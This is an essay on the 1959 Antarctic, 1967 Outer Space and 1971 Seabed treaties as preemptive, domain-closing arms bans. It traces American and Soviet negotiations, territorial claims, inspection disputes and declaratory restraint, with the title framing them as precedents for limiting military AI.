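# Banning Weapons Before They Are Fielded: the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed Treaties and Their Lessons for Military AI

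## What a preemptive ban is, and the three treaties in outline

Between 1959 and 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union joined three treaties that keep weapons out of places where neither country had yet stationed any. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 closes Antarctica to military use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bars them from the floor of the deep ocean. Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and others of comparable effect, although neither of the two later treaties defines the term.

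During the years when the two governments agreed to three treaties excluding weapons from places where they had none, they failed to limit the nuclear weapons they already had. They agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere and in 1968 to discourage other countries from acquiring the bomb, but neither agreement capped or reduced their arsenals. The US stockpile peaked at roughly 31,000 warheads in 1967, the year the Outer Space Treaty took effect. The two governments signed the first agreements to cap their strategic weapons on 26 May 1972, eight days after the Seabed Treaty entered into force.

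Officials saw the contrast at the time. In March 1969 Gerard Smith asked the White House for authority to propose a seabed treaty, arguing that of everything on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference, only the seabed "appears to be negotiable" (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, 1969).

### Terms

A preemptive ban is an agreement that prohibits a weapon or a military use before any party has fielded it. A weapon is fielded once operating forces have it and can use it, so a design, a prototype or a test does not count. The term is unrelated to preemptive attack. *Outer Space Treaty May Ban Strike Weapons*, a letter to Arms Control Today by George Bunn and John Rhinelander, calls the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties "nonarmament" treaties. Both men were lawyers who had served in the US government during arms control negotiations of the 1960s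 and 1970s. Their term distinguishes these treaties from disarmament, because the parties have nothing to dismantle.

All three treaties are also domain-closing treaties, meaning preemptive bans defined by the place they cover. The weapon itself may already be familiar. By 1967 both superpowers had nuclear warheads on bombers, missiles and submarines, but neither had fielded one in orbit. Other preemptive bans apply to a weapon everywhere. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for instance, forbids the use on any battlefield of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the defense analysts Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre list both kinds as successful preemptive regulations, along with the bans on biological weapons and on using the environment as a weapon. The ban on biological weapons fits the definition poorly, since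 the United States held stocks of them until Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the 1972 treaty that outlawed them was therefore partly ordinary disarmament.

Governments can also ban a weapon from a region where people live, as they did in 1967 when they created the Latin American nuclear-free zone. *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, Atomic Archive's reproduction of a State Department history, groups that zone with the three treaties. The main parties to the Latin American treaty, however, are states without nuclear weapons, which renounce them on their own soil. In the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, the nuclear powers accepted the main obligation, for areas largely or wholly outside their borders.

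Most arms control instead limits existing arsenals, the spread of a technology, or the use of a weapon in war. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia lets each side keep its weapons up to an agreed number, so somebody has to count them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognized nuclear powers keep their bombs and the other members agree to do without. Rules on use leave the weapon in military hands but restrict what commanders may do with it. Lamberth and Scharre cite the 1907 Hague rule against bombing undefended cities and the old requirement that submarines surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Germany at first tried to follow the submarine rule in the First World War and found that surfacing exposed its boats to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. A preemptive ban spares armed forces the choice between following a rule and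 protecting themselves, at least at the start, because no commander yet depends on the weapon.

An agreement can prohibit research on a weapon, its possession, or only its deployment. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits development, production and stockpiling, while the domain-closing treaties mostly prohibit only deployment. In the *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, parties undertake not to "emplant or emplace" the forbidden weapons on the seabed, or any structure specifically designed for storing, testing or using them there. Emplacement means fixing a weapon or its launcher on or under the seabed, not carrying it through the water above. The text does not prevent a party from designing a seabed launcher, building one and storing it ashore. The Outer Space Treaty likewise allows governments to study orbital weapons on the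 ground. A party could therefore comply fully with either treaty and stay fairly close to the capability it had renounced.

The treaties also differ in how much military activity they exclude. Demilitarization bans all military uses of a place, though officials sometimes preferred the term "non-militarization" where there had been none before. Denuclearization bans only nuclear weapons. In the seabed talks, the Soviet Union first sought demilitarization, while the United States sought denuclearization. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (1969), Smith welcomed a new Soviet draft for "focusing on denuclearization rather than demilitarization of the seabed" and considered the change a substantial move toward the American position. The finished treaty goes slightly further than denuclearization because it also covers chemical and biological weapons. The Antarctic Treaty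 demilitarizes Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty demilitarizes the Moon and other celestial bodies but forbids only weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

### The treaties compared

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1 December 1959 | 27 January 1967 | 11 February 1971 |
| Entered into force | 23 June 1961 | 10 October 1967 | 18 May 1972 |
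| Parties | 58 (January 2026) | 118 (early 2026) | 94 (2014) |
| Area | Everything south of 60° South | Earth orbit, the Moon and other celestial bodies, and the rest of outer space | Seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond a 12-mile coastal zone |
| What it bans | All military measures, including bases, maneuvers and weapons tests; nuclear explosions; disposal of radioactive waste | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space; on celestial bodies, also bases, maneuvers and tests of any weapon | Emplacement of weapons of mass destruction, and of facilities specifically designed to store, test or use them |
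| What stays lawful | Military personnel and equipment that support science or another peaceful purpose | Missiles that pass through space; military satellites; on the usual reading, conventional weapons in orbit | Submarines; conventional military equipment on the seabed; a coastal state's own emplacements inside its 12-mile zone |
| How parties check compliance | Observers may enter any station at any time, and may board ships and aircraft where they load or unload | Visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, after reasonable notice; no inspection of objects in orbit | Observation without interference, then consultation, inspection by agreement, and referral to the UN Security Council |
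| How a party may leave | No general right; two years' notice, and only if an amendment from a review conference has failed to take effect within two years | Written notice, which takes effect after one year | Three months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events that jeopardize its supreme interests |

NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* and *Outer Space Treaty* summarize the obligations under each treaty. Many reference pages give outdated numbers of parties. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, in *Environment* (2026), lists 58 parties to the Antarctic Treaty, of which 29 carry out substantial research there and meet regularly as "consultative parties". Only these 29 may vote or appoint inspectors. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a space-policy nonprofit, counted 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty in the spring of 2025. *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*,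 in the Dutch government's treaty register, shows that Latvia joined that May and Malaysia in October, bringing the total to 118.

Two entries in the table are less settled than they look. One concerns conventional weapons in orbit. Most governments have treated them as lawful because the Outer Space Treaty names only weapons of mass destruction, and a guide by the International Trade Centre confirms that carrying weapons through space remains permissible. Bunn and Rhinelander point out, however, that Article I requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries. In their view, a large majority of the parties could legitimately interpret this as a ban on orbiting weapons built to strike satellites or missiles, but the parties have not done so.

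The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. Summaries often give it a minimum life of thirty years, but the thirty years refer to when any consultative party could first call a review conference, in 1991. A government that dislikes the outcome of a review can give notice of withdrawal only after an amendment has failed. The Seabed Treaty is far easier to leave. Each party decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, and if so can withdraw on three months' notice.

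### From general disarmament to partial measures

The United Nations took up disarmament in its first year, and the United States and the Soviet Union almost immediately disagreed over whether controls or disarmament should come first. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. It would send inspectors into member states, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. Within days the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that governments first outlaw and destroy the bombs and settle the controls afterward. The United States would not surrender its monopoly in return for a promise, and the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, would not open its territory to foreign inspectors.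 Verification became harder as both countries accumulated nuclear material after the Soviet test of 1949, and by 1955 even Soviet diplomats conceded that inspection could not rule out hidden weapons production. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the general problem that one side needs transparency to be sure the other is complying, but that transparency may also expose weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war. Because whole arsenals were under negotiation, each government had a great deal to expose.

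From 1954 a UN subcommittee of five powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada) responded by moving away from comprehensive plans and toward lists of partial measures. The Western list of August 1957 included a pause in nuclear testing, an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, and a proposal, which Bunn and Rhinelander trace to the Eisenhower administration, to ensure that objects sent into space served only peaceful purposes. The Western governments offered the list as a single package, which the Soviet Union refused, and the subcommittee never met again. Governments did not begin negotiating items from the package separately until 1958. Test-ban talks opened in Geneva that October, and Eisenhower had already invited eleven other governments to discuss a treaty for Antarctica. A treaty on an empty continent could be agreed without settling the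 balance of forces in Europe and checked without sending inspectors into Soviet or American weapons plants. General disarmament remained the official goal, and Nikita Khrushchev put a plan for it to the UN in September 1959. At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet side wanted the seabed treaty to promise further talks on full demilitarization. In his talking points, Smith suggested that the United States "take the sting out of this" by tying those talks to general and complete disarmament, presumably because nobody expected such disarmament soon.

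By 1969 the partial approach had become a policy with a stated rationale. On 18 March, as the Geneva conference reconvened, the White House released President Nixon's instructions to Smith, *Letter From President Nixon to the U.S. Representative* (1969). Nixon wrote that a seabed agreement, like the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, would "prevent an arms race before it had a chance to start". The rest of the letter shows that little else was within reach. Disagreement over verification was blocking a comprehensive test ban. The delegation was to explore ideas on chemical and biological weapons while it waited for a UN study, and Nixon could only hope that political conditions would soon allow talks on strategic arms. Even on the seabed, Smith had asked for authority to propose a specific treaty, but Nixon told him to seek discussion of "the factors necessary" for one.

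The strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki that November. In his greeting to the delegation, which the American Presidency Project reproduces as *Message to Ambassador Gerard C. Smith*, Nixon listed the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties among the "important steps" of the past. He ranked the new negotiation, which covered forces both countries had already built, among the most momentous ever entrusted to an American delegation.

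## Demilitarization and the making of the Antarctic Treaty

The Antarctic Treaty negotiations grew out of a territorial dispute. By the mid-1950s, seven governments claimed parts of Antarctica. Australia, France, New Zealand and Norway each had a separate sector, while the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped, as Americas Quarterly notes. All three claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends toward South America and which American officials then called the Palmer Peninsula.

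The United States made no claim to Antarctic territory and recognized no other country's claim. In 1924 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes said that discovery gave a country no valid title unless actual settlement followed, and nobody had settled Antarctica. From 1934, American diplomats also reserved any rights that American explorers might have earned. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes how, for two decades, the government quietly authorized acts that could support a future claim, including the Navy's large expedition of 1946–47. The Soviet Union likewise recognized no claims and reserved its own rights.

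*History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963), a State Department lecture, recounts how the overlapping claims led to gunfire. Britain asked Argentina and Chile to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but they refused. In 1948 Britain sent two warships to the area. In 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British explorers who had landed on the peninsula, and forced them back onto their ship. The following year Argentines and Chileans each put up a hut beside a British airstrip on Deception Island, and the British tore down both.

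The United States had already tried to settle the dispute through shared ownership. On 9 August 1948 it sent the seven claimants a note favoring a condominium, meaning joint sovereignty over the whole continent. The United States would make its own claim and become the eighth co-owner. According to Muntean, every claimant except Britain and New Zealand rejected the idea immediately. The rejections are unsurprising, since each country would have exchanged a sector it regarded as national territory for a share in joint sovereignty.

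Chile replied with a more modest plan by the jurist Julio Escudero. Governments would keep their claims, let one another's scientists travel freely, and set aside the question of ownership for five to ten years. American officials repeatedly redrafted this "standstill" until 1955 without success, but its main idea reappeared in the treaty.

### The Geophysical Year and the Soviet stations

During the International Geophysical Year, which ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958, scientists from about 67 countries coordinated their observations of the earth, the atmosphere and the sun. Its planners wanted stations spread evenly across Antarctica, so governments built them without much regard for which country claimed the land. The United States set up seven, one of them jointly with New Zealand and another at the South Pole. The Soviet Union built its main base, Mirny, on the coast of the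 sector that Australia claimed.

The scientific work of the International Geophysical Year was supposed to have no political implications, but that understanding covered only the Year itself. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows that in June 1957 Eisenhower and his advisers adopted a plan to announce the full American claim as soon as the Year was no longer a major consideration. They also wanted to spend less. Eisenhower thought the United States would probably need no permanent stations after 1958, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about the cost to his department. The United States was therefore preparing to claim a large part of Antarctica while withdrawing from much of it, and had no reason to expect the Soviet Union to withdraw too.

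Paul Daniels, a veteran ambassador, took over the Antarctic problem at the State Department in September 1957 and held secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand the next month. In January 1958 he twice met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. At the first meeting, on 10 January, Admiral Arleigh Burke complained that the Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, in the New Zealand sector, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records his suggestion that the United States, Australia and New Zealand jointly assert sovereignty over everything they claimed between them. Robert Murphy of the State Department worried that the Soviet Union might announce a claim before Washington had decided which areas it wanted.

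By 24 January Daniels was arguing for an international regime that included the Soviet Union. He said the Soviets would probably keep their bases anyway, and a regime would at least let others observe them. The Chiefs opposed internationalization, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Burke objected that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviet Union did not. He also wanted a more careful definition of "demilitarization", because anyone could easily convert an airfield to military use. General Clyde Eddleman proposed "non-militarization" instead, meaning that nobody would use Antarctica for purely military purposes, and Daniels agreed this was probably the better term.

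### The National Security Council meeting of 6 March 1958

The dispute reached Eisenhower on 6 March, when his National Security Council considered a new draft policy, NSC 5804. It proposed that the claimants and other interested countries, including the Soviet Union, jointly administer a demilitarized Antarctica. Gerard Smith, who would press for a seabed treaty eleven years later, attended as an assistant secretary of state. According to the memorandum of the meeting (National Security Council, 1958), Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, began by explaining that the Chiefs wanted to deny the Soviet Union any voice in running Antarctica. They also wanted the United States to claim territory as soon as possible, including areas inside other countries' sectors.

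Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that he had at first agreed with the Chiefs about excluding the Soviets and making a broad American claim. He had changed his mind about exclusion because most of the other countries would not support it and he saw no way to push the Soviets out of Antarctica without using force. He had also turned against a broad claim because it would immediately provoke rival ones. He thought the United States could still get a regime that kept everyone's military bases off the continent. He considered the Australians' worry about such bases legitimate and thought Washington should share it if it looked ahead twenty years or more.

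Burke, who was standing in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said little about what American forces might do in Antarctica. He cited the poor record of negotiations with the Russians and warned that other governments might not share American views. He expected the Soviet Union to win the propaganda battle and feared that it would suggest administering other areas the same way. He added that Soviet claims were weak because the explorer Bellingshausen had sailed around Antarctica in 1819–20 without landing. Eisenhower pointed out that Burke had not dealt with the possibility of a Soviet base, which the United States could remove only by force. Burke replied that he doubted whether bases there were practicable.

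Burke's reply did not help his case, because if bases were impracticable, the United States would lose nothing by renouncing them. He presumably meant that it might not gain much either, but that left only his objections to Soviet membership and the precedent. Dulles had already explained why he could not avoid Soviet membership. The precedent was more serious. Five months earlier, Poland had proposed a nuclear-free zone in central Europe, where American nuclear weapons supported NATO's defense. A treaty endorsing such zones at the South Pole might make it harder to refuse them in Germany.

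Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, accepted that the United States would have to work with the Soviets but doubted that they would agree to its terms. He urged the Council not to seek any agreement it could not enforce, and warned that enforcement would be expensive and that the United States would bear most of the cost. Dulles answered that everyone agreed there was no likelihood of military use in the immediate future. But he pointed out that nobody had seen much advantage in Alaska when the United States bought it, and said Antarctica too might eventually prove to have considerable military value. He therefore expected the expense to arise "perhaps 25 years from now". Quarles still thought the time to conclude the agreement was "the time when we propose to enforce the agreement", not years earlier. The memorandum records no direct answer, only Eisenhower's remark that inspection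 would be a very tough problem.

Dulles and Quarles agreed that the military value of Antarctica lay far in the future, but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Quarles had a point, because a government that gives up nothing by making a promise may break it once keeping it requires a sacrifice. But his rule would have postponed negotiations until some government wanted bases in Antarctica and so had a reason to refuse. By 1958 Alaska had bomber bases and radar stations facing the Soviet Union, and neither superpower would have easily negotiated them away. Dulles did not draw this implication from his comparison with Alaska, at least in the surviving summary.

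The Council adopted the policy after adding a footnote that allowed the United States to leave part of Antarctica out of the joint administration. Dulles had the disputed peninsula in mind. Eisenhower approved the result as NSC 5804/1. The aims Muntean quotes from it are, in order, preventing military use, freedom of research, free access, equal rules for any future economic development, and joint administration by the countries directly concerned.

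### From the invitation to the conference

On 2 May 1958 the United States invited eleven governments to negotiate: the seven claimants plus Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union. All eleven had worked in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, announced the invitation the next day as a way to continue the Year's cooperation after it ended in December. The internal case for inviting the Soviet Union was that the Russians were already in Antarctica and, in the words of an official document that Muntean quotes, "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave".

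All eleven countries accepted. Over roughly the next sixteen months, diplomats from the twelve countries held about sixty secret meetings in Washington to narrow their differences before a formal conference. The negotiators dropped the joint administration that the Council had approved. The treaty instead provides for regular meetings at which the parties consult and recommend measures to their governments. According to Beck's *Fifty years on*, some commentators later considered this a lost opportunity to internationalize the region. This arrangement was also much easier for Argentina and Chile to accept than an outside body governing land they regarded as their own.

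The conference opened on 15 October 1959, at a good moment. Khrushchev had visited the United States in September, and the test-ban talks in Geneva had made some progress. Beck thinks it fortunate that the twelve governments finished when they did, because five months later the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations between the two countries broke down.

Sovereignty still complicated even minor business. The delegates considered an interim arrangement for the period before the treaty took effect. Chile objected that this would amount to a provisional treaty that its parliament had never ratified, and proposed consultation through normal diplomatic channels instead. Herman Phleger, the head of the American delegation, reported the exchange to the secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. The twelve governments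 signed the treaty on 1 December.

### How the freeze on claims made demilitarization possible

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests but allows military personnel and equipment in support of science or another peaceful purpose. The American program could not have operated without this exception, because the Navy transported and supplied it. Daniels had promised the Chiefs in January 1958 that nobody intended to interfere with such operations.

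The rule therefore depends on what people are doing, not on whether they are military personnel or use military equipment, much as Eddleman had suggested. A naval transport plane may land scientists at McMurdo, but the same crew may not use the runway to practice an invasion. Burke's complaint about airfields still applies, since a government can keep a runway that would be useful in war without breaking the treaty. Article VII opens every station to observers from the other consultative parties, which helps them find out what a facility is actually for.

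Article IV leaves existing territorial claims unchanged. No government gives up a claim, or the basis for one, by joining the treaty, and none has to recognize another's. Nothing a party does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Australia could therefore still regard its sector as Australian, even though the United States regarded it as belonging to no one. Escudero had proposed a standstill of five to ten years, whereas Article IV lasts as long as the treaty does.

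Article I would have been very hard to agree on without this freeze. Britain had sent warships to the peninsula, and Argentina and Chile had built huts there, because a country that claims territory needs to show authority over it. A country that ignores a rival's display of authority may appear to consent to it. As long as such displays affected legal title, a claimant that agreed to withdraw its forces would have put its claim at risk. Under Article IV, a country cannot strengthen its claim by keeping a garrison or weaken it by ignoring a rival's. Claimants could also admit foreign inspectors to their stations without implying that the land was not theirs.

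The freeze also applied to the Soviet stations, so the presence of Soviet scientists at Mirny could not strengthen a Soviet claim to the Australian sector, however long they stayed. Both the Soviet claim that worried the Chiefs and the American claim that they wanted became unlawful.

John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, identified a "fear of chaos" over the claims as a principal reason for the treaty. Heap, whom Beck quotes, did not think the negotiators had altruism in mind. They gained little from the treaty, but each stood to lose something without it. Beck similarly wrote that Antarctica had "essentially a negative strategic utility". Governments had little wish to militarize it themselves and mostly wanted to deny it to their rivals. When all parties feel that way, a ban that applies to everyone gives each of them most of what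 it wants.

### The dispute over nuclear explosions

Article I already banned weapons tests, so the remaining question was whether governments could set off nuclear explosions in Antarctica for other purposes. American scientists were then promoting nuclear charges as a cheap way to dig harbors and canals, and at the Geneva talks the United States was proposing rules that would allow such explosions under a test ban. It was reluctant to accept a complete ban in Antarctica that might weaken its case in Geneva.

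In early November 1959 Australia and Argentina offered a compromise draft that prohibited non-military nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica "except after prior notice to and consultation among" the parties. A government would have had to announce its plans and hear objections, but the others could not have stopped it. The Soviet Union proposed ending the sentence at "Antarctica", which would have left a total ban. According to Phleger, the Soviet delegates argued that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection.

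That argument was sound, because a nuclear charge for excavation works in much the same way as a bomb. A government could learn something about weapons from an explosion it described as engineering, and an observer would have trouble disproving that description. However, the Soviet Union did not treat the ban as essential, and its delegates said they could also accept a treaty with no article on the subject.

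The southern governments cared more about restricting nuclear explosions. Argentina preferred a total ban and would accept its own draft only if the conference could not agree on anything stronger. Chile also wanted to prohibit all nuclear testing, but was willing to permit the use of atomic energy if every party approved. New Zealand listed four options in order of preference: complete prohibition, explosions by unanimous consent, the Australian-Argentine text, and leaving the matter to the later consultative meetings. These countries had reason to be strict because they lay closer to any fallout than either superpower did. Americas Quarterly puts the Antarctic Peninsula 600 miles from Patagonia.

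The final text of Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica. It also provides that if all the consultative parties join a wider international agreement on nuclear energy, including explosions, its rules will apply in Antarctica too. This made the ban easier for Washington to accept, because a deal at Geneva that permitted peaceful explosions could have replaced it. No such deal followed, and the ban still stands. The treaty still allowed nuclear power, and the US Navy ran a small reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972.

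### Scientific cooperation or anti-nuclear opinion

The treaty is usually credited to scientific cooperation and American leadership. Muntean argues that the Geophysical Year proved that the superpowers and the rival claimants could work together, and that the Eisenhower administration set out to make the arrangement permanent. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, however, considers American policy strategic and "less enlightened than it is frequently portrayed", and attributes the ban on nuclear explosions partly to the anti-nuclear movement of the 1950s. He writes that the United States initially opposed the ban because it hoped to reserve the right to conduct nuclear tests.

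The American records mostly support Moore's account of the motives. At the January meeting with the Chiefs, according to the State Department memorandum, Mansfield Sprague of the Defense Department described the basic issue as finding the arrangement under which the United States would "come out best vis-à-vis the Soviet Union". Nobody at the March meeting argued for demilitarization on the grounds that it would help science. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) likewise says that Washington led the negotiations partly because it feared the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica.

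The United States acted from selfish motives, but it still led the effort to make the treaty. The State Department designed the policy, Eisenhower approved it against the Chiefs' advice, and the United States invited the Soviet Union and hosted the talks. Besides creating goodwill, the Geophysical Year brought the Soviet Union onto the continent, which made a treaty without the Soviets pointless. It also supplied a list of countries to invite that did not depend on whose claims were valid, and its approaching end forced Washington to decide what should come next.

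Moore's argument about public opinion is harder to confirm. Protest against nuclear fallout was a political force by 1959, and the nuclear powers had suspended their tests the year before. But Argentina, Chile and New Zealand would have had good reason to oppose explosions near their shores even without a protest movement. The movement may well have taught them how far fallout could travel, however. There is better evidence that Article V was not an American initiative. Musto writes that the Argentine delegation did more than any other to secure the ban on peaceful explosions, and the conference record shows that the Soviet Union and the southern countries asked for more than the proposed compromise.

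The US Senate approved the treaty in 1960 by 66 votes to 21. Opponents repeated the Chiefs' objections, doubting that the Soviets would keep their word and regretting that the United States had never claimed any territory. The administration had at first liked that an Antarctic agreement seemed to have no bearing on wider disarmament talks, but by then it had changed its mind, and Phleger told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. Burke had expected the Soviet Union to suggest the same scheme for other areas, and it later did so for the seabed.

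## From declared restraint to binding law: the Outer Space Treaty

The twelve Antarctic governments signed a binding treaty nineteen months after Eisenhower's invitation, without first making a weaker agreement. The ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit took more than five years and began with promises that nobody could enforce. American officials first said publicly that they had no plans for such weapons. The UN General Assembly then asked all countries not to orbit them. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a government that ignores one may suffer politically but breaks no legal obligation. Governments did not turn the request into law until 1967.

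### Resolution 1721 and the spy satellites

The first step was the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space*, better known as Resolution 1721, which did not concern weapons. In it, the Assembly commended two principles to states "for their guidance": international law, including the UN Charter, applies in outer space, and every country may explore and use space but none may claim part of it as territory. The Assembly's record shows that it adopted the text without a vote on 20 December 1961.

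American officials had drafted the resolution and were content with it. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, which an interagency committee prepared in 1962, states that the United States had no legal obligations in space but considered itself bound by the resolution as national policy. The United States could comply easily by registering its satellite launches with the UN, since governments had not agreed on what a registration had to contain. In return it gained support for the idea that space, like the high seas, was open to everyone, so that a satellite passing over the Soviet Union was not trespassing.

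That idea mattered because the United States had been photographing Soviet territory from orbit since August 1960. The Soviet Union objected, and in 1962 it proposed a declaration of principles that would have outlawed reconnaissance satellites. Kennedy responded on 26 May 1962 with *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), or NSAM 156, which asked the State Department to form a committee and find a negotiating position that would protect the satellites while allowing work on disarmament.

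The committee soon had a specific proposal to consider. That spring the Canadian foreign minister, Howard Green, had surprised American negotiators in Geneva by suggesting a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. Stephen Buono's *The Cosmic Bomb* (2025) explains that both superpowers had previously offered such a ban only as part of general and complete disarmament. The American plan of April 1962, for example, would have banned weapons of mass destruction from orbit and enforced the ban by inspecting space vehicles and requiring advance notice of every launch, including the vehicle's track.

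Inspection of this kind would have endangered the reconnaissance program. An inspector who examined a satellite for a warhead might find a camera, and advance notice of a launch would help the Soviet Union hide things from the satellite or attack it. The officials concluded in their draft report that the United States could not accept general requirements for advance notice, inspection before launch or a declaration of every satellite's equipment, except in some specifically defined disarmament agreements. The United States had more to hide in orbit than the Soviet Union, which had been the country with secrets to keep from inspectors in Baruch's day.

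The committee split over whether to propose a separate ban. The Defense Department and CIA representatives opposed one. They expected the Soviet Union to use the debate to condemn reconnaissance satellites, and thought it might even accept an inspected ban on weapons if the ban also ended reconnaissance. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Kennedy had set up in 1961, considered these risks manageable. Supporters of a ban argued that it would be easier to keep weapons out of space than to remove them once an arms race had begun there. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union could lift heavier payloads, so it was better placed to spring a surprise. If it accepted a ban that did not cover reconnaissance, attacking American satellites later would do it more political damage.

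### A promise without inspection

According to Buono, the committee at first recommended firm opposition to a separate ban because such a ban did not provide for inspection. Kennedy asked whether anyone had considered a declaratory ban, in which each side would state its intentions and monitor the other by its own means. Nobody had fully studied the idea, so he ordered more work on it. He also asked whether the United States had to demand inspection everywhere "regardless of our own possible interest in declaratory agreements in special cases".

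Orbital weapons were a good candidate for an exception. A declaration would keep inspectors away from the reconnaissance satellites, and the United States would give up nothing it wanted to build. On 5 September 1962, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced the policy in a speech in South Bend, Indiana. *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), an ACDA paper later released by the National Reconnaissance Office, quotes him as saying, "We have no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit." He said he could think of no greater stimulus to a Soviet effort than an American one, and added, "This we will not do."

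Gilpatric's statement was new because it made American restraint public, but it did not bind the United States, and he warned that his country would follow if the Soviet Union put such weapons in space. The United States gave up little by making the statement, since it had no program to cancel and Gilpatric did not regard orbital bombs as a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. But the statement gave Soviet planners a reason not to hurry, and an American government that later wanted orbital bombs would have to explain its change of mind.

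The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to going further. They thought orbital weapons might soon compete with land- and submarine-based missiles. They also feared that a ban would hamper military space programs, set a precedent for arms control without inspection and allow the Soviet Union to develop a weapon in secret without fear that the Americans would overtake it. Kennedy nevertheless approved ACDA's recommendations on 2 October 1962. Kaysen's *Memo to the Secretary of State* (1962) conveyed the decision as NSAM 192 and added that Kennedy wanted to be told before anyone proposed a ban at the UN. NSAM 192 committed only his administration, but it gave American diplomats a position to offer Moscow.

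The Soviet Union rejected the offer two weeks later, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis. When ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, approached Foreign Minister Gromyko and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin on 17 October, they replied that the United States would also have to remove its bases from Europe and Asia. Soviet negotiators were still treating orbital weapons as part of a larger bargain over forces the United States already had and wanted to keep in place.

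### The Committee of Principals, 8 October 1963

The missile crisis made both governments more willing to negotiate. In June 1963 Mexico proposed a draft treaty against stationing nuclear weapons in space. On 8 July the Committee of Principals, a group of senior American officials who oversaw arms control policy, discussed large cuts in existing missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed cuts of 50 to 75 percent. CIA Director John McCone said American intelligence could not reliably determine how many missiles the Soviet Union kept. But officials had already approved discussing with Moscow a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

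On 19 September Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space "here and now". Kennedy repeated the American intention the next day. The Soviet Union wanted a joint declaration, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered its draft too formal. The principals met again on 8 October to decide what kind of agreement to accept.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows that domestic politics largely determined the form of the restraint. The Senate had approved the test-ban treaty only two weeks earlier, and ACDA's director, William Foster, reported concern in Congress that the administration was rushing into another agreement. Under Secretary of State George Ball had just spoken to Kennedy, who disliked anything resembling an executive agreement with the Soviet Union and thought a General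 Assembly resolution would avoid trouble with Congress. Mexico and Canada would probably introduce one anyway, so it made sense for the two superpowers to agree on the text first.

Inspection caused less difficulty than it had a year earlier. Foster noted that the arrangement would not provide for it and that the Joint Chiefs now opposed accepting it in this case, but he did not want to lose the right to raise the matter later. According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the solution was to include language in the American statement at the UN that allowed the United States to reopen the question of verification, or to withdraw if necessary.

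The CIA's representative, Louis Marengo, asked whether the Soviet Union would agree not to debate other uses of space. Rusk thought it would. He said the Soviets seemed to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance, and apparently had reconnaissance satellites of their own. Marengo replied that this had been the CIA's only problem. Buono calls Soviet acceptance of spy satellites "the biggest prize of all" from the resolution. The resolution may have reinforced that acceptance, but it probably did not cause it, since by Buono's own account Soviet attitudes had changed by the summer of 1963, mainly because the Soviet Union's satellites had become useful to it. That change removed the main American objection to a ban.

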